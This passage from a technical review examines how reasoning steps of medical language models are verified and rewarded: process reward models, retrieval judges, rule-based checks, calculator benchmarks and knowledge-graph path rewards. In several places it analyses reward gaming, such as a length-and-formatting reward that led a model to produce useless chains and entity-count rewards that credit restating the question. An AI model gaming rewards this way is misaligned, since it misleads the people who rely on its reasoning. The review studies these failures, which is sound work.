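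The chains come from Med-PRM's training set, without the step labels. Zhang and colleagues describe the chain labels as human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues report that humans annotated only 180 steps. The chain labels therefore probably record whether the final answer matched the answer key. If so, the throat chain would be labeled 1, and a verifier that looked up penicillin allergy and rejected the amoxicillin step would get no credit for doing so.

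The ablation separates the effect of training from that of searching. These are accuracies on MedQA for two models that write the chains:

| Model writing the chains | No verifier | Trained verifier, no search | Trained verifier with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.96% | 69.60% | 70.54% |
| AlphaMed 7B | 71.01% | 76.12% | 77.14% |

Search adds about one percentage point in each case. The rest of the gain comes from training and from sampling many chains, since a plain majority vote alone raises Qwen2.5 to 66.38%. Zhang and colleagues call retrieval essential for questions that exceed the model's own knowledge. A one-point gain on a whole exam is compatible with that, but they don't report results for those questions separately.

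Med-TIV's worked example suggests why the gain is small. A man develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and the question asks how the responsible drug works. The chain attributes the ringing to taxanes, which stabilise microtubules. Med-TIV starts from the fact that doctors usually treat this cancer with cisplatin, searches for cisplatin's side effects, confirms that they include hearing damage, and concludes that the answer should be DNA cross-linking. The decisive fact, that cisplatin is the usual treatment, came from the model's training, and the search only confirms the side effect. Med-TIV also judges the chain largely by solving the question itself.

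Training without step labels avoids the errors of automatic step labeling and needs far fewer chains than the 111,000 that Zhang and colleagues list for Med-PRM. But the verdict covers the whole chain, so although Med-TIV's written analysis may identify a faulty step, training does not reward it for identifying the right one. An attempt that rejects a flawed chain for an imaginary reason gets the same reward as one that finds the real error, and the sound opening steps of the Graves' chain get no credit.

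The reward also doesn't train the verifier to decide when to search or what to ask, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may lead to poor or redundant searches. *FaithMed* (2026) instead gives a model that answers medical questions feedback on its searches. A judge scores each step against the parts of evidence-based medicine that apply to it: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. A step that launches a search must meet the criteria for acquiring evidence, and a step that follows a successful search must appraise and apply the results. The program then compares each step only with others taken in similar circumstances. The feedback depends on how the judge interprets the rubric.

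### PULSE: deciding which steps need a search

Only some steps need to be checked against a retrieved document. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to predict which ones do from the internal state of the model that writes the chain. They define a factual error as a step with at least one factual claim that is "incorrect or unsupported by established domain knowledge".

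Each step is judged on its own. A step that repeats an earlier false claim is an error, but a valid inference from a false premise isn't. In one example, a model wrongly states that blood flow in the leg veins has three phases, invents a mechanism for this, and then picks the answer that matches. All three steps count as errors because each makes a false claim of its own. The definition still puts false and unsupported claims in the same class.

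A GPT model labelled the steps and, as in Med-PRM, could see the correct answer. It was told not to mark a step wrong merely for disagreeing with that answer, which is the opposite of Med-PRM's instruction. Two graduate students then checked every chain with a wrong final answer against medical or biological references. They also checked a sample of about 400 steps from chains with right answers and found over 95% of the labels in that sample accurate.

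The detector itself reads no documents. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and changes that vector at every layer. PULSE averages the vectors of a step's tokens at each layer, which gives h₁, h₂ and so on. Over a range of mainly middle and late layers, it then computes

turn at layer l = angle(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / angle(h_first, h_last)

movement at layer l = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖h_last − h_first‖

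The movements add up to exactly 1 if the vector moves in a straight line, and to more than 1 if it takes any detour. The vector's path tends to be less steady in steps with factual errors. A small neural network turns these numbers into a probability of error. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the program searches for evidence and has the model rewrite the step.

This method would be a weak verifier. On exam questions held back from training, it flagged 86% of the faulty steps written by Qwen2.5 7B, but half of the steps it flagged were correct. It is more useful for deciding when to search, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary search. Zhao and colleagues report that it matches the accuracy of searching at every step with 72% fewer searches.

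That result depends on an unusually helpful library. GPT-5.1 wrote it for each benchmark after seeing the questions, the correct answers and the model's chains, and a filter then removed statements that gave the answers away. With public sources the picture changes:

| Questions and source | No search | Search at every step | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 *JAMA* clinical cases, medical textbooks | 51.4% | 45.4% | 47.6% |
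| 600 MedQA questions, StatPearls | 61.7% | 61.3% | 63.5% |

On the *JAMA* cases, every form of retrieval made the answers worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the textbooks and to retrieved passages that were related to the case but not to the point in doubt. On MedQA, PULSE answered 11 more questions correctly than the no-search baseline. These models were answering questions rather than judging reasoning chains, but a judge that reads documents faces the same distractions.

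### Guidelines that don't fit the patient

A correct guideline can support a bad step if the guideline is for a different kind of patient. The amoxicillin step is an example. It would probably pass under PULSE's definition, because its general claim about first-line treatment is correct and the rest of the step is a recommendation.

*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) addresses this with a stricter question. Its judge reads the case so far, the current step and a guideline, and may answer YES only if both the patient's information clearly supports the step and the step agrees with the guideline. Amoxicillin fails the first condition if the allergy appears in the case history. A step also fails if it is premature or skips a required check.

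A retrieved passage can support a step that comes at the wrong time. In one of the *JAMA* cases that Zhao and colleagues examine, an eight-year-old girl has membranes on her retinas that suggest a genetic disorder, neurofibromatosis type 2. A rival retrieval method fetched a relevant passage about early surgery for such membranes, and the model recommended surgery. The right next step was to take a family history and order genetic testing. A judge that compared the recommendation only with the passage would have found support for it.

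The two-part question still gets a single YES or NO answer. A NO could mean that the step conflicts with the guideline, came too early or lacks evidence, and a doctor would respond differently to each.

### Guidelines that conflict or go out of date

For a patient with both arthritis and chronic kidney disease, arthritis guidelines may recommend an anti-inflammatory drug that kidney disease guidelines advise against. A step that prescribes the drug is both supported and contradicted, and its label may depend on which passage ranks higher in the search. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) traces such conflicts mainly to fragmented organisations, different readings of the evidence and inconsistent terminology. It proposes repairing the guidelines themselves, starting by rewriting each recommendation as a condition-action pair.

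Standard retrieval returns the most relevant passage without checking whether another source disagrees. *ARCagent* (2026) checks for conflicts as part of the search. It reports 95.3% accuracy on a benchmark about ME/CFS, or chronic fatigue syndrome, six points above a version that retrieves first. Guidance on ME/CFS is known to conflict, so the gain may be smaller in other fields.

Ranking sources by authority is another option. Lu and colleagues have a language model grade each retrieved document from 1 for the most credible kind of evidence to 6 for the least, and reward their model with the average of 7 minus the grade. Documents graded 1, 2 and 6 would give a reward of (6 + 5 + 1) / 3 = 4. This favours strong evidence over weak, but it provides no way to choose between two conflicting guidelines of the same grade.

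A step can faithfully follow the 2015 edition of a guideline and contradict the current one, so a "supported" label should include the date of the edition used. Exam benchmarks rarely test whether a verifier can handle outdated guidelines. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most of these benchmarks cover textbook knowledge that has long been stable. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point, then tests models on real guideline changes. Good results on MedQA are therefore weak evidence of how a verifier handles superseded advice.

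Showing the judge the exam's answer key can make scoring worse. If the key predates a change in practice, Med-PRM's prompt requires the judge to score a step 0 when it follows the new guideline and departs from the old answer.

### True steps that the search misses

A correct step can also fail the check because the search doesn't find its source. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports a study in which experts assessed 30,800 retrieved passages for relevance. The top passages were often irrelevant, and the retrieved material covered only 33% of the statements a good answer needed. If the same figure held for reasoning steps, which differ from these statements, a judge that rejected every step without a retrieved source would reject about two-thirds of the correct steps.

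A lenient judge would accept steps based on medical knowledge from its training rather than on the retrieved documents. Med-PRM's prompt favors strict judgments, but its judge has a good deal of that knowledge and doesn't have to quote the passage it relied on. A label of 1 therefore doesn't show whether the step was accepted because a document supported it.

Searching again for the specific claim, which Med-TIV can do but Med-PRM can't, should help unless the library lacks the source. Zhang and colleagues say their library is likely to have gaps in recent findings, rare diseases and regional guidelines. A failed search counts against a step only if the search would probably have found a source had the step been true. That is a fair assumption for the first-line treatment of a sore throat, but a poor one for a new drug or a disease with a few hundred known patients.

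## Checking steps against written clinical rules and formulas

Free-text guidelines need a judge to interpret them, but some medical rules are exact enough for a program to apply. A deterministic check is a program that applies such a rule and always returns the same verdict for the same step. It doesn't need a search or a trained judge, but it needs the right rule and the right inputs, and the inputs are harder to get right.

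### Questions about how a trial was run

Before reviewers combine clinical trials in a systematic review, they judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far its design or conduct could have distorted the result. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews, divides this work into domains, each with its own questions. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, use these questions to train a language model. For the domain that covers random allocation, the model must answer four:

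1. Does the paper report how the trial assigned patients to groups?
2. Was the method random?
3. Could anyone have predicted the next assignment?
4. Is an imbalance between the groups at the start likely?

A short program turns the answers into a judgement. It goes down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

| Answer | Risk of bias |
|---|---|
| Method not reported | Moderate |
| Method not random | High |
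| Assignments predictable | Moderate |
| Imbalance likely | High |
| None of these | Low |

Pronesti and colleagues call their method Verifiable Process Reward Models (VPRMs). Despite the name, the verifier isn't a PRM in the usual sense, because it is a program and nobody trains it. The model under training names each question, writes some reasoning and picks an answer from a fixed list. The program then computes

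step reward = w₁ × (question matches the reference) + w₂ × (answer matches the reference)

total reward = sum of the step rewards + reward for the right final judgement

Suppose a trial assigned patients alternately as they arrived. The method is reported, but it is predictable and not random, so the risk of bias is high even though the groups look balanced. A model could instead call the method random and unpredictable, suspect an imbalance, and also arrive at "high". A reward based only on the final judgement would be the same for both chains. If both weights are 0.5, each match counts as 1 and the final judgement is worth 1, the correct chain earns 5 and the faulty one 3.5.

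Training then favours attempts with above-average rewards, as in Med-TIV. The program checks every step, but the total reward applies to the whole chain, as in C-MIG.

### How much the step rewards helped

Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,425 examples, each pairing a trial with one domain of bias. They compared VPRM with a reward for the final judgement only. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for low, moderate and high risk, with each level counting equally however rare it is.

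| Test set | Cases | Final judgement only | VPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest | 1,846 | 70.2 | 76.7 |
| RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | 906 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| RoBBR, other reviews | 2,489 | 45.1 | 47.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 6.5 points comes from the first test set. The step rewards also helped with a second training algorithm, but the gains were smaller, at 3.3, 3.5 and 1.7 points.

On CochraneForest, a model rewarded for its final judgement and for asking the right questions in order, whatever its answers, scored 71.8. Most of the gain therefore came from checking the answers. Without any reward for the final judgement, VPRM scored only 35.3. This is surprising, since a program could apply the rule to correct answers and get the judgement. Either the model hadn't learned to answer the questions correctly or it wasn't applying the rule to its answers.

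Learned verifiers did badly in the same test. Adding step scores from a language-model judge to the final reward gave 56.1, and adding scores from Med-PRM gave 53.4. The paper's text says these verifiers improved on outcome-only training, but its figure for outcome-only training is 70.2. Med-PRM was trained on exam questions, so it may have been poorly suited to judging trial methods.

Pronesti and colleagues also measured *coherence*, the share of cases in which the model's final judgement matches the result of applying the rule to its own answers. Their best model reached 89.5%, compared with 50.7% for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B without this training. They report that 75.0% of cases were both coherent and correct, which doesn't fit the 87.9% accuracy they give for the same model and test set. Even if the final judgement were right in all of the 10.5% of cases that were incoherent, accuracy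 would be only 85.5%.

### Where the reference answers come from

Someone has to read the trial paper to know whether "random" is the right answer. The final judgements came from the Cochrane data, but Llama 3.1 405B wrote the answers to the individual questions, with the correct judgement included in its prompt. Two master's students checked 20 of the resulting chains and accepted 96.7% of the answers. The program therefore applies a fixed test of whether an answer agrees with another language model's reading.

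Seeing the judgement helps that model most when a trial is low-risk, because only one set of answers leads to "low" under the allocation rule. The reference answers for such a trial therefore add nothing to the final label. "High" and "moderate" can each result from several sets of answers, so the step answers add information there, but the judgement doesn't reveal which answers are right.

The final judgements can also be disputed. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) note in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* that reviewers vary in how they assess bias. Pronesti and colleagues prove that training favours correct chains on average, but they assume that correct chains already receive higher rewards, which depends on the quality of the reference answers.

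The program also does not check the reasoning the model writes before each answer, so a model that makes up a sentence and attributes it to the methods section still gets full marks if it picks the right option.

### A score that is right for the wrong reasons

Clinical scores are a simpler kind of rule. Doctors use CHA₂DS₂-VASc to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex, and 2 points each for age 75 or over and a previous stroke or similar clot.

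A 72-year-old woman with hypertension and varicose veins scores 3, with one point each for age, hypertension and sex. A model that omits the point for sex and counts the varicose veins as vascular disease also gets 3, although the vascular disease item covers arterial problems such as a past heart attack.

| Item | Correct points | Model's points | Item check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
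| Hypertension | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Female sex | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| Vascular disease | 0 | 1 | Fail |
| All other items | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | Pass |

An answer check passes the chain because its total of 3 is correct, but an item check finds both errors. The errors still matter because the chain records arterial disease the patient doesn't have, and the same model would give a similar woman without varicose veins a 2 instead of a 3.

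The table covers the case where the program has the correct points for this patient. Without them, the program can still check that every item has a value, that an age of 72 earns one point rather than two, and that the points add up to the stated total. It can also catch the missing point for sex if the record stores sex in a separate field. But rejecting the vascular point requires reading the note and knowing what that item covers.

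### Grading each part of a calculation

MedCalc-Bench tests this kind of work with just over 1,000 questions based on patient notes, covering 55 calculators. Some calculators add up points, and others use an equation, for instance to estimate kidney function. The original grading checks only the final result and accepts equation-based answers within 5% of the reference.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, separately grade the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer. A chain passes only if all four are right. Under this scheme, GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 62.7% to 43.6%.

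Some of that fall has another cause, because Wang and colleagues also tightened the numerical tolerance. In their worked case, a man has a measured sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527, and the question asks for his sodium corrected for high blood sugar:

correct: 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

model: 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4

The model used the wrong coefficient and did not subtract 100. The original grading accepts any answer from 130.4 to 144.1, so this one passes. The stricter tolerance would reject it without anyone checking the formula. The 19-point fall therefore probably overstates how often wrong steps lead to right answers. No tolerance would reject the CHA₂DS₂-VASc chain, however, because its total is exactly right.

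The grader was also a language model, even for the arithmetic, which a program could have checked exactly. On 46 questions, it agreed with medical experts on 90.2% of formula verdicts and 88.1% of arithmetic verdicts, but only 78.3% of verdicts on the extracted values, where the experts agreed with each other 84.8% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

Later work separates the parts further. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) put the formula or scoring table into the prompt, and the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Much of the benchmark's difficulty evidently came from having to remember formulas, which doctors look up. He recommends supplying the rule and grading the extracted values and the final answer separately. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) scores the choice of calculator and the gathering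 of patient data separately from the computed value, and *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) adds cases that require several calculators or nested ones.

### When the checking program is wrong

If a deterministic check contains an error, it repeats that error in every case the error affects. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in MedCalc-Bench's own calculator code. One was a misspelling of "liver disease" that left every patient with the condition without the points for it, so a model that scored these patients correctly would disagree with the reference.

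Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimate that at least 27% of the benchmark's original test labels are wrong or impossible to compute. GPT-4 had extracted the values for these labels, and scripts had combined them. Some errors came from misread values and others from faulty code. Some questions also made no sense for the patient, such as one that asked for a sodium correction for high blood sugar when the patient's blood sugar was low.

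Ye and colleagues had five runs of a newer model recompute each label and kept the results on which the runs largely agreed. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. Their answers matched the recomputed labels in 74% of cases and the original labels in 20%, though these rates apply only to disputed cases. The team also trained two copies of the same model, one on each set of labels. On the physicians' 50 cases, the copy trained on the recomputed labels averaged 51.9%, and the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%.

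### Reading the note is still a judgement

A rule specifies how to combine the inputs, but a person or program still has to find them in a note or paper. Wang and colleagues built a system that looks up the formula a language model needs and runs the arithmetic as code. With Llama 3.1 8B, formula errors fell by 77.5% and arithmetic errors by 82.6%, but wrongly extracted values fell by only 21.3% and misjudged clinical findings by 26.9%. In one example, the note describes a "diffusely distended" abdomen. The score gives points for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) but doesn't specify whether this description counts.

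Krohn-Grimberghe attributes only 3 to 5 percentage points of MedCalc-Bench's difficulty to extraction, based on tests with a much stronger model, GPT-5.2. But tidy case descriptions may inflate models' extraction scores. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, which used written vignettes, eleven models extracted traditional risk factors with F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99.

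Results were weaker on routine hospital reports. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* describes a test on 255 patients at a German heart centre, in which language models extracted the inputs for CHA₂DS₂-VASc and other scores, and a program computed them. Agreement with expert-reviewed scores averaged 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, compared with 0.32 for the models alone and 0.31 for the treating physicians. Using a program for the computation clearly helped. Most of the remaining disagreement presumably comes from reading the reports, since a correctly written program adds without error.

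Programs can catch some reading errors. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a clinical calculator that flags implausible values and inconsistent units so that the model can extract them again. Such a check should catch an error that Ye and colleagues found, in which GPT-4 gave an impossible albumin value, probably taken from the hemoglobin result. It would usually miss a creatinine result from the wrong day, because the value would look plausible.

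None of these works estimates what share of clinical reasoning has rules of this kind, and Pronesti and colleagues list the need for such rules as a limitation of their method. Wang and colleagues collected 785 formulas from MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, but that count doesn't show how many steps in a typical chain use a formula. In the throat case, a rule against giving penicillins after penicillin anaphylaxis would reject the amoxicillin step if the program had the allergy as an input. A scoring rule could estimate how likely a streptococcal infection is, but it couldn't settle the diagnosis. No formula can check the medical fact that antibiotics lower the risk of rheumatic fever.

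## Medical knowledge graphs as sources of reasoning paths

Formulas and scoring rules cover only a few clinical steps. A knowledge graph covers many more because it reduces medicine to very simple facts. Each fact is a triple, made up of two entities and the relation between them, such as (streptococcal pharyngitis, may be treated with, amoxicillin). Triples that share an entity join into a path:

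pus on the tonsils → *may be a sign of* → streptococcal pharyngitis → *may be treated with* → amoxicillin

Each triple is one hop, so this path goes from a finding to a disease to a drug in two hops. If reasoning is judged against the graph, a step is correct when it states a triple in the graph, and a chain is correct when its triples connect the case to the answer. Both triples are true in general, but the path ends in the drug that the patient in the throat case must not take.

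Two graphs recur in this work. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a large collection of medical concepts and the relations between them. *Leaps Beyond the Seen* (Ting, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a UMLS triple that links "dyspnea care" to "breathlessness care management" through the relation "focus of". PrimeKG, built for precision medicine, connects entities such as diseases, drugs, genes and symptoms. Researchers have used paths through knowledge graphs to guide the writing of training text and to reward a model during training. Some build a separate small graph for each case.

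### MedReason: paths as a scaffold for training text

Chains written by a general model can contain false medical claims even when they read well. In one example, GPT-4o concluded that early steroids are not strongly effective in acute respiratory distress syndrome, which contradicts published findings. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MedReason*, try to prevent such errors by giving GPT-4o paths from PrimeKG before it writes:

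1. GPT-4o lists the medical entities in a question and in its correct answer.
2. A program matches each entity to a node in PrimeKG. It takes an exact match if there is one, and otherwise the closest node, provided the text similarity is above 0.85. If neither works, GPT-4o chooses from the closest candidates.
3. The program finds the shortest paths from each question entity to each answer entity, and GPT-4o keeps up to three per pair.
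4. GPT-4o reads the question, the answer and the paths, and writes a chain as if it had discovered the paths itself.
5. GPT-4o answers the question from the chain alone. The chain stays in the dataset only if that answer is correct.

For a question about medulloblastoma, a brain tumour, one path ran from difficulty walking through ataxia (poor coordination) to the tumour.

The team started with about 55,000 questions from seven datasets and dropped roughly 9,000 because the question or answer contained no usable entity, for instance when the answer was a number. The final filter cut the remaining 45,725 chains to 32,682. It removed half of the chains for PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, but only 6% of those for MedQA.

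The graph constrains the result less than this sequence suggests. GPT-4o's writing prompt includes an instruction to ignore the paths if none seem relevant or correct, and no later step compares the finished chain with the graph. The final check covers only whether the chain leads to the right answer, so a chain with a false step can pass if its answer is correct.

Wu and colleagues trained two small models on these chains and compared them with copies trained on the HuatuoGPT-o1 chains, which GPT-4o wrote without a graph. These are average accuracies over eight tests:

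| Training chains | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 36.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 49.9% | 42.1% |
| MedReason | 51.2% | 44.7% |

The MedReason chains gave higher average accuracy, although the HuatuoGPT-o1 chains did better on MedQA with both models. The comparison doesn't isolate the graph's effect, because MedReason also has about 12,000 more chains and its training questions include some set aside from two of the test benchmarks. The obvious control would be to have GPT-4o write chains for the same questions without any paths. Wu and colleagues instead report an ablation of the final filter, in which filtering raised average accuracy by 1.1 points.

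MedReason also asked clinicians from seven specialties to compare anonymised pairs of reasoning chains, one from each dataset. The clinicians picked the chain that was more accurate and easier to understand, or skipped the pair. Each specialty covered more than 25 questions. Clinicians in all seven specialties chose MedReason's chains more often, with 100% of choices in gastroenterology and over 80% in dermatology and oncology. This is decent evidence that doctors prefer these chains, but the question mixed accuracy with readability, and a preferred chain can still contain errors.

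One of the MedReason paper's examples contains several factual errors, although the paper labels its reasoning accurate. A woman with type 2 diabetes vomits food she ate hours earlier, and the question asks which change to her medication would best control her blood sugar. The model trained on MedReason correctly answers that she should add dapagliflozin. But its chain calls dapagliflozin a DPP-4 inhibitor, when it is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a different class of drug. The chain also says that semaglutide blocks the receptor it in fact activates, and cites cholesterol results that don't appear in the case. The rival chain chose the wrong drug, but it put dapagliflozin in the right class and recognised the vomiting as a sign of delayed stomach emptying. PrimeKG was used to create the model's training data, but the model wrote this answer without using a graph.

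### Rewarding a chain for following a path

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, bring the graph into training more directly. A program walks a path through a graph based on UMLS, and a language model writes a multiple-choice question around it. Every question therefore comes with a reference path. If T(P) is the set of words that name the entities on the path, and T(r) is the set of words in the model's chain, then

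coverage = (words of T(P) that also occur in T(r)) / (words of T(P))

path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two match, 1.5)

A penalty reduces this reward for repetitive text. The answer adds 0.1 if it is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong.

Take the path from pus on the tonsils to amoxicillin, count each of its three entities as one word, and assume no repetition penalty:

| Chain | Path reward | Answer reward | Total |
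|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, names all three entities | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Right answer, names two | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Right answer, names one | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, names all three | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A correct chain that takes a different route can thus earn no more than a wrong one that mentions everything on the path.

The formula counts entities and ignores the relations between them, so "this is not streptococcal pharyngitis" gets the same reward as "this is streptococcal pharyngitis". The first entity on a path will often appear in the question and the last in one of the options, so a chain can get part of the reward by restating the question and going through the options. Kansal and Jha added the two-entity condition to discourage trivial matches, but a chain could meet it by restating the question. An algorithm in their appendix extracts and checks whole triples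 from the chain, which would be a stricter test than the formula in the main text.

One rejected reward was easier to game. It gave credit for length, numbered lists and words such as "therefore", and the model learned to produce useless chains.

Training had two stages. The model first imitated worked solutions to 19,660 questions and then practised on another 5,000 with the rewards. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions generated from graph paths in the same way:

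| Reward in the second stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No second stage | 70.9% |
| Answer only, crediting right answers | 79.5% |
| Answer only, with the larger penalty for wrong ones | 79.5% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Path plus credit for right answers | 68.0% |
| Path plus the larger penalty for wrong answers | 82.2% |

The path reward adds 2.7 points to the best answer-only result. It also works surprisingly well alone, perhaps partly because a path that ends at the answer reveals the answer. But combining it with the ordinary answer reward produced a worse model than having no second stage, so the benefit depends on the exact training setup. When Kansal and Jha skipped the imitation stage, the path reward did worse than the answer-only reward at all three training sizes where they compared the two.

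Their larger claim is that the reward teaches a model to combine facts. The model was trained on paths of one to three hops and tested on paths of up to five. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the full method beat imitation alone by 7.5 points on four-hop questions and by 11.1 points on five-hop questions. These figures don't separate the effect of the path reward from that of the answer reward, which accounted for most of the second-stage gain in the smaller model. More hops also may not mean harder reasoning, since the model got 89.3% of the five-hop questions right, compared with 83.6% overall.

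The same graph supplied the training questions, the rewards and the test questions, and the paper reports no results on an independent exam, so its results may not transfer to other tasks. Kansal and Jha cite work by Khatwani and colleagues that used language models as reward models for graph reasoning and found that the skill transferred poorly to diagnosis. They attribute the poor transfer to a lack of training that builds up from simple facts.

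### MedCEG: a graph for each case

A general graph contains nothing about the individual patient. *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a small graph for each of about 10,000 difficult cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an explanation that reaches the correct answer. Three other language models extract triples from the explanation, and a program keeps those that at least two of the models found. One of the three models then identifies the node closest to the correct answer, and the program works backward from that node to collect everything that leads to it. Finally, the program removes shortcuts by deleting a direct link A → C if the graph also contains A → B → C.

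MedReason does the opposite and looks for the shortest path to keep reasoning concise. Both are reasonable stylistic preferences, but neither depends on which path better explains the patient's illness.

During training, a language model turns each new chain into triples, and the program compares them with the reference graph on three measures:

- *Node coverage* takes each entity in the reference, finds the most similar entity in the chain, and averages the similarities.
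- *Structural correctness* is the share of reference triples that the chain recovers.
- *Chain completeness* is the share of reference triples in the largest connected group of recovered ones.

Suppose the reference explains how a childhood throat infection can leave an adult breathless:

1. streptococcal pharyngitis → *can trigger* → acute rheumatic fever
2. acute rheumatic fever → *can cause* → mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve)
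3. mitral stenosis → *raises* → pressure in the left atrium
4. pressure in the left atrium → *causes* → lung congestion
5. lung congestion → *causes* → breathlessness

A chain names all six entities but never says that the raised pressure causes the congestion. It recovers triples 1, 2, 3 and 5, so structural correctness is 4/5 = 0.8. The largest connected group consists of the first three triples, which makes chain completeness 3/5 = 0.6. With the paper's weights,

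reasoning score = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.86

Chain completeness depends on where the gap falls. It would be 0.8 if the chain had omitted only triple 5, and 0.4 if it had omitted only triple 3. The connected group doesn't have to include the conclusion. In the worked example, the group stops at the left atrium and the score is still 0.6.

The reasoning score makes up 30% of the total reward, the right answer 60% and the format 10%. With a right answer, the example chain would receive about 0.96, and a chain that named the six entities without connecting any of them would receive 0.85. This difference is small, but it matters when several attempts at the same question get the answer right, because training compares those attempts with each other.

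Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.0% on the three benchmarks related to the training data. Training it to imitate explanations rewritten from the graphs raised this to 53.2%, and further training with the graph reward raised it to 56.9%. About three-quarters of the gain came from the imitation stage. The percentages here are simple averages of the individual benchmark scores. The paper's table gives higher averages for its own models, such as 58.6% for the final one, which don't match those scores.

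The ablations are more favourable to the reward. Mu and colleagues report that training on the answer alone brought only marginal gains over imitation. Removing chain completeness lowered scores on the related benchmarks by about two points, a larger drop than from removing either of the other two measures, even though chain completeness has the smallest weight. Performance collapsed when the full graph replaced the trimmed one, possibly because the full graph left the model too little room to explore.

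MedCEG's evaluation also covered the reasoning itself, in 2,000 correctly answered cases per model. A panel of language models gave MedCEG 8.64 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the best rival, a model trained on MedReason. AlphaMed, which had learned only from final answers, matched MedCEG's 75.4% on MedQA but averaged 0.98 out of 2 for logical coherence. Human experts scored 500 of the chains, and 73.6% of the panel's scores were within half a point of theirs. This agreement is hard to interpret without a correction for chance, because most scores could fall close together anyway.

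### True links that don't explain the patient

A path made entirely of true triples can still be the wrong explanation. One question in Kansal and Jha's test concerns a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who has trouble eating enough during chemotherapy. The right answer is to consider the harm that some anabolic steroids can do to a fetus. The path printed with the question passes through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, a cancer drug, before reaching pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. The case mentions neither brain tumours nor hydroxycarbamide, and the model's chain rightly omits both, but including them would have increased its path reward.

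That chain also includes the false claim that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age", which undermines its later argument for contraception. Counting entity names can't detect this error.

The generated questions can have the same fault. Another describes a man with a hormone-secreting tumour and low antibody levels. The keyed answer is protein loss through the gut, caused by diarrhoea and "complement hyperactivation" (overactivity of one part of the immune system). His levels of the complement proteins C3 and C4 are normal, so the case does not support the second cause.

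Some paths also contain links that aren't medical facts. Ting and colleagues train a program to find paths that help a model write hospital discharge instructions. When the program moves between categories of concept, such as from disorders to procedures, it can use a "cluster leap", a link chosen for text similarity. The reward for a path depends on the concepts it shares with the real discharge instructions, so the program is rewarded for leaping to the right concept even if the path gives no reason for the leap.

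A graph built from the case should do better, because it can include the patient's history. But in the throat case, MedCEG would probably discard the key fact, her penicillin allergy, because it works backward from the exam answer, acute rheumatic fever, and the allergy doesn't lead to that diagnosis. The reward also measures only how much of the reference a chain recovers, so adding "she should start amoxicillin" wouldn't reduce the reward.

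Lu and colleagues also compare chains with graphs built for each question, but they divide the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both graphs. If a chain contains all four reference entities and four others, MedCEG's node coverage is 1.0, while this overlap is 4/8 = 0.5. Their measure would penalise both the amoxicillin step and a sound warning about the allergy, because each adds something that is not in the reference.

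### What a triple leaves out

A basic triple doesn't record probability, timing or severity. Group A streptococcus and common viruses can both cause a sore throat, and the two triples look alike although viruses are the more frequent cause. A triple linking a drug to kidney damage doesn't show whether the damage takes a day or ten years, or whether it is mild enough to accept. Negation is also a problem because a diagnosis often depends on what is absent, and a graph mostly records what is connected.

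MedCEG's extraction prompt is meant to preserve some of this information in the relation, using phrases such as "rules out" and "high risk of" and converting time into terms such as "acute" and "chronic". This is better than dropping the information, though "acute" is less precise than a two-hour history. The program then matches relations by text similarity, which may not reliably distinguish "is associated with" from "is not associated with".

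### Missing steps and bad matches

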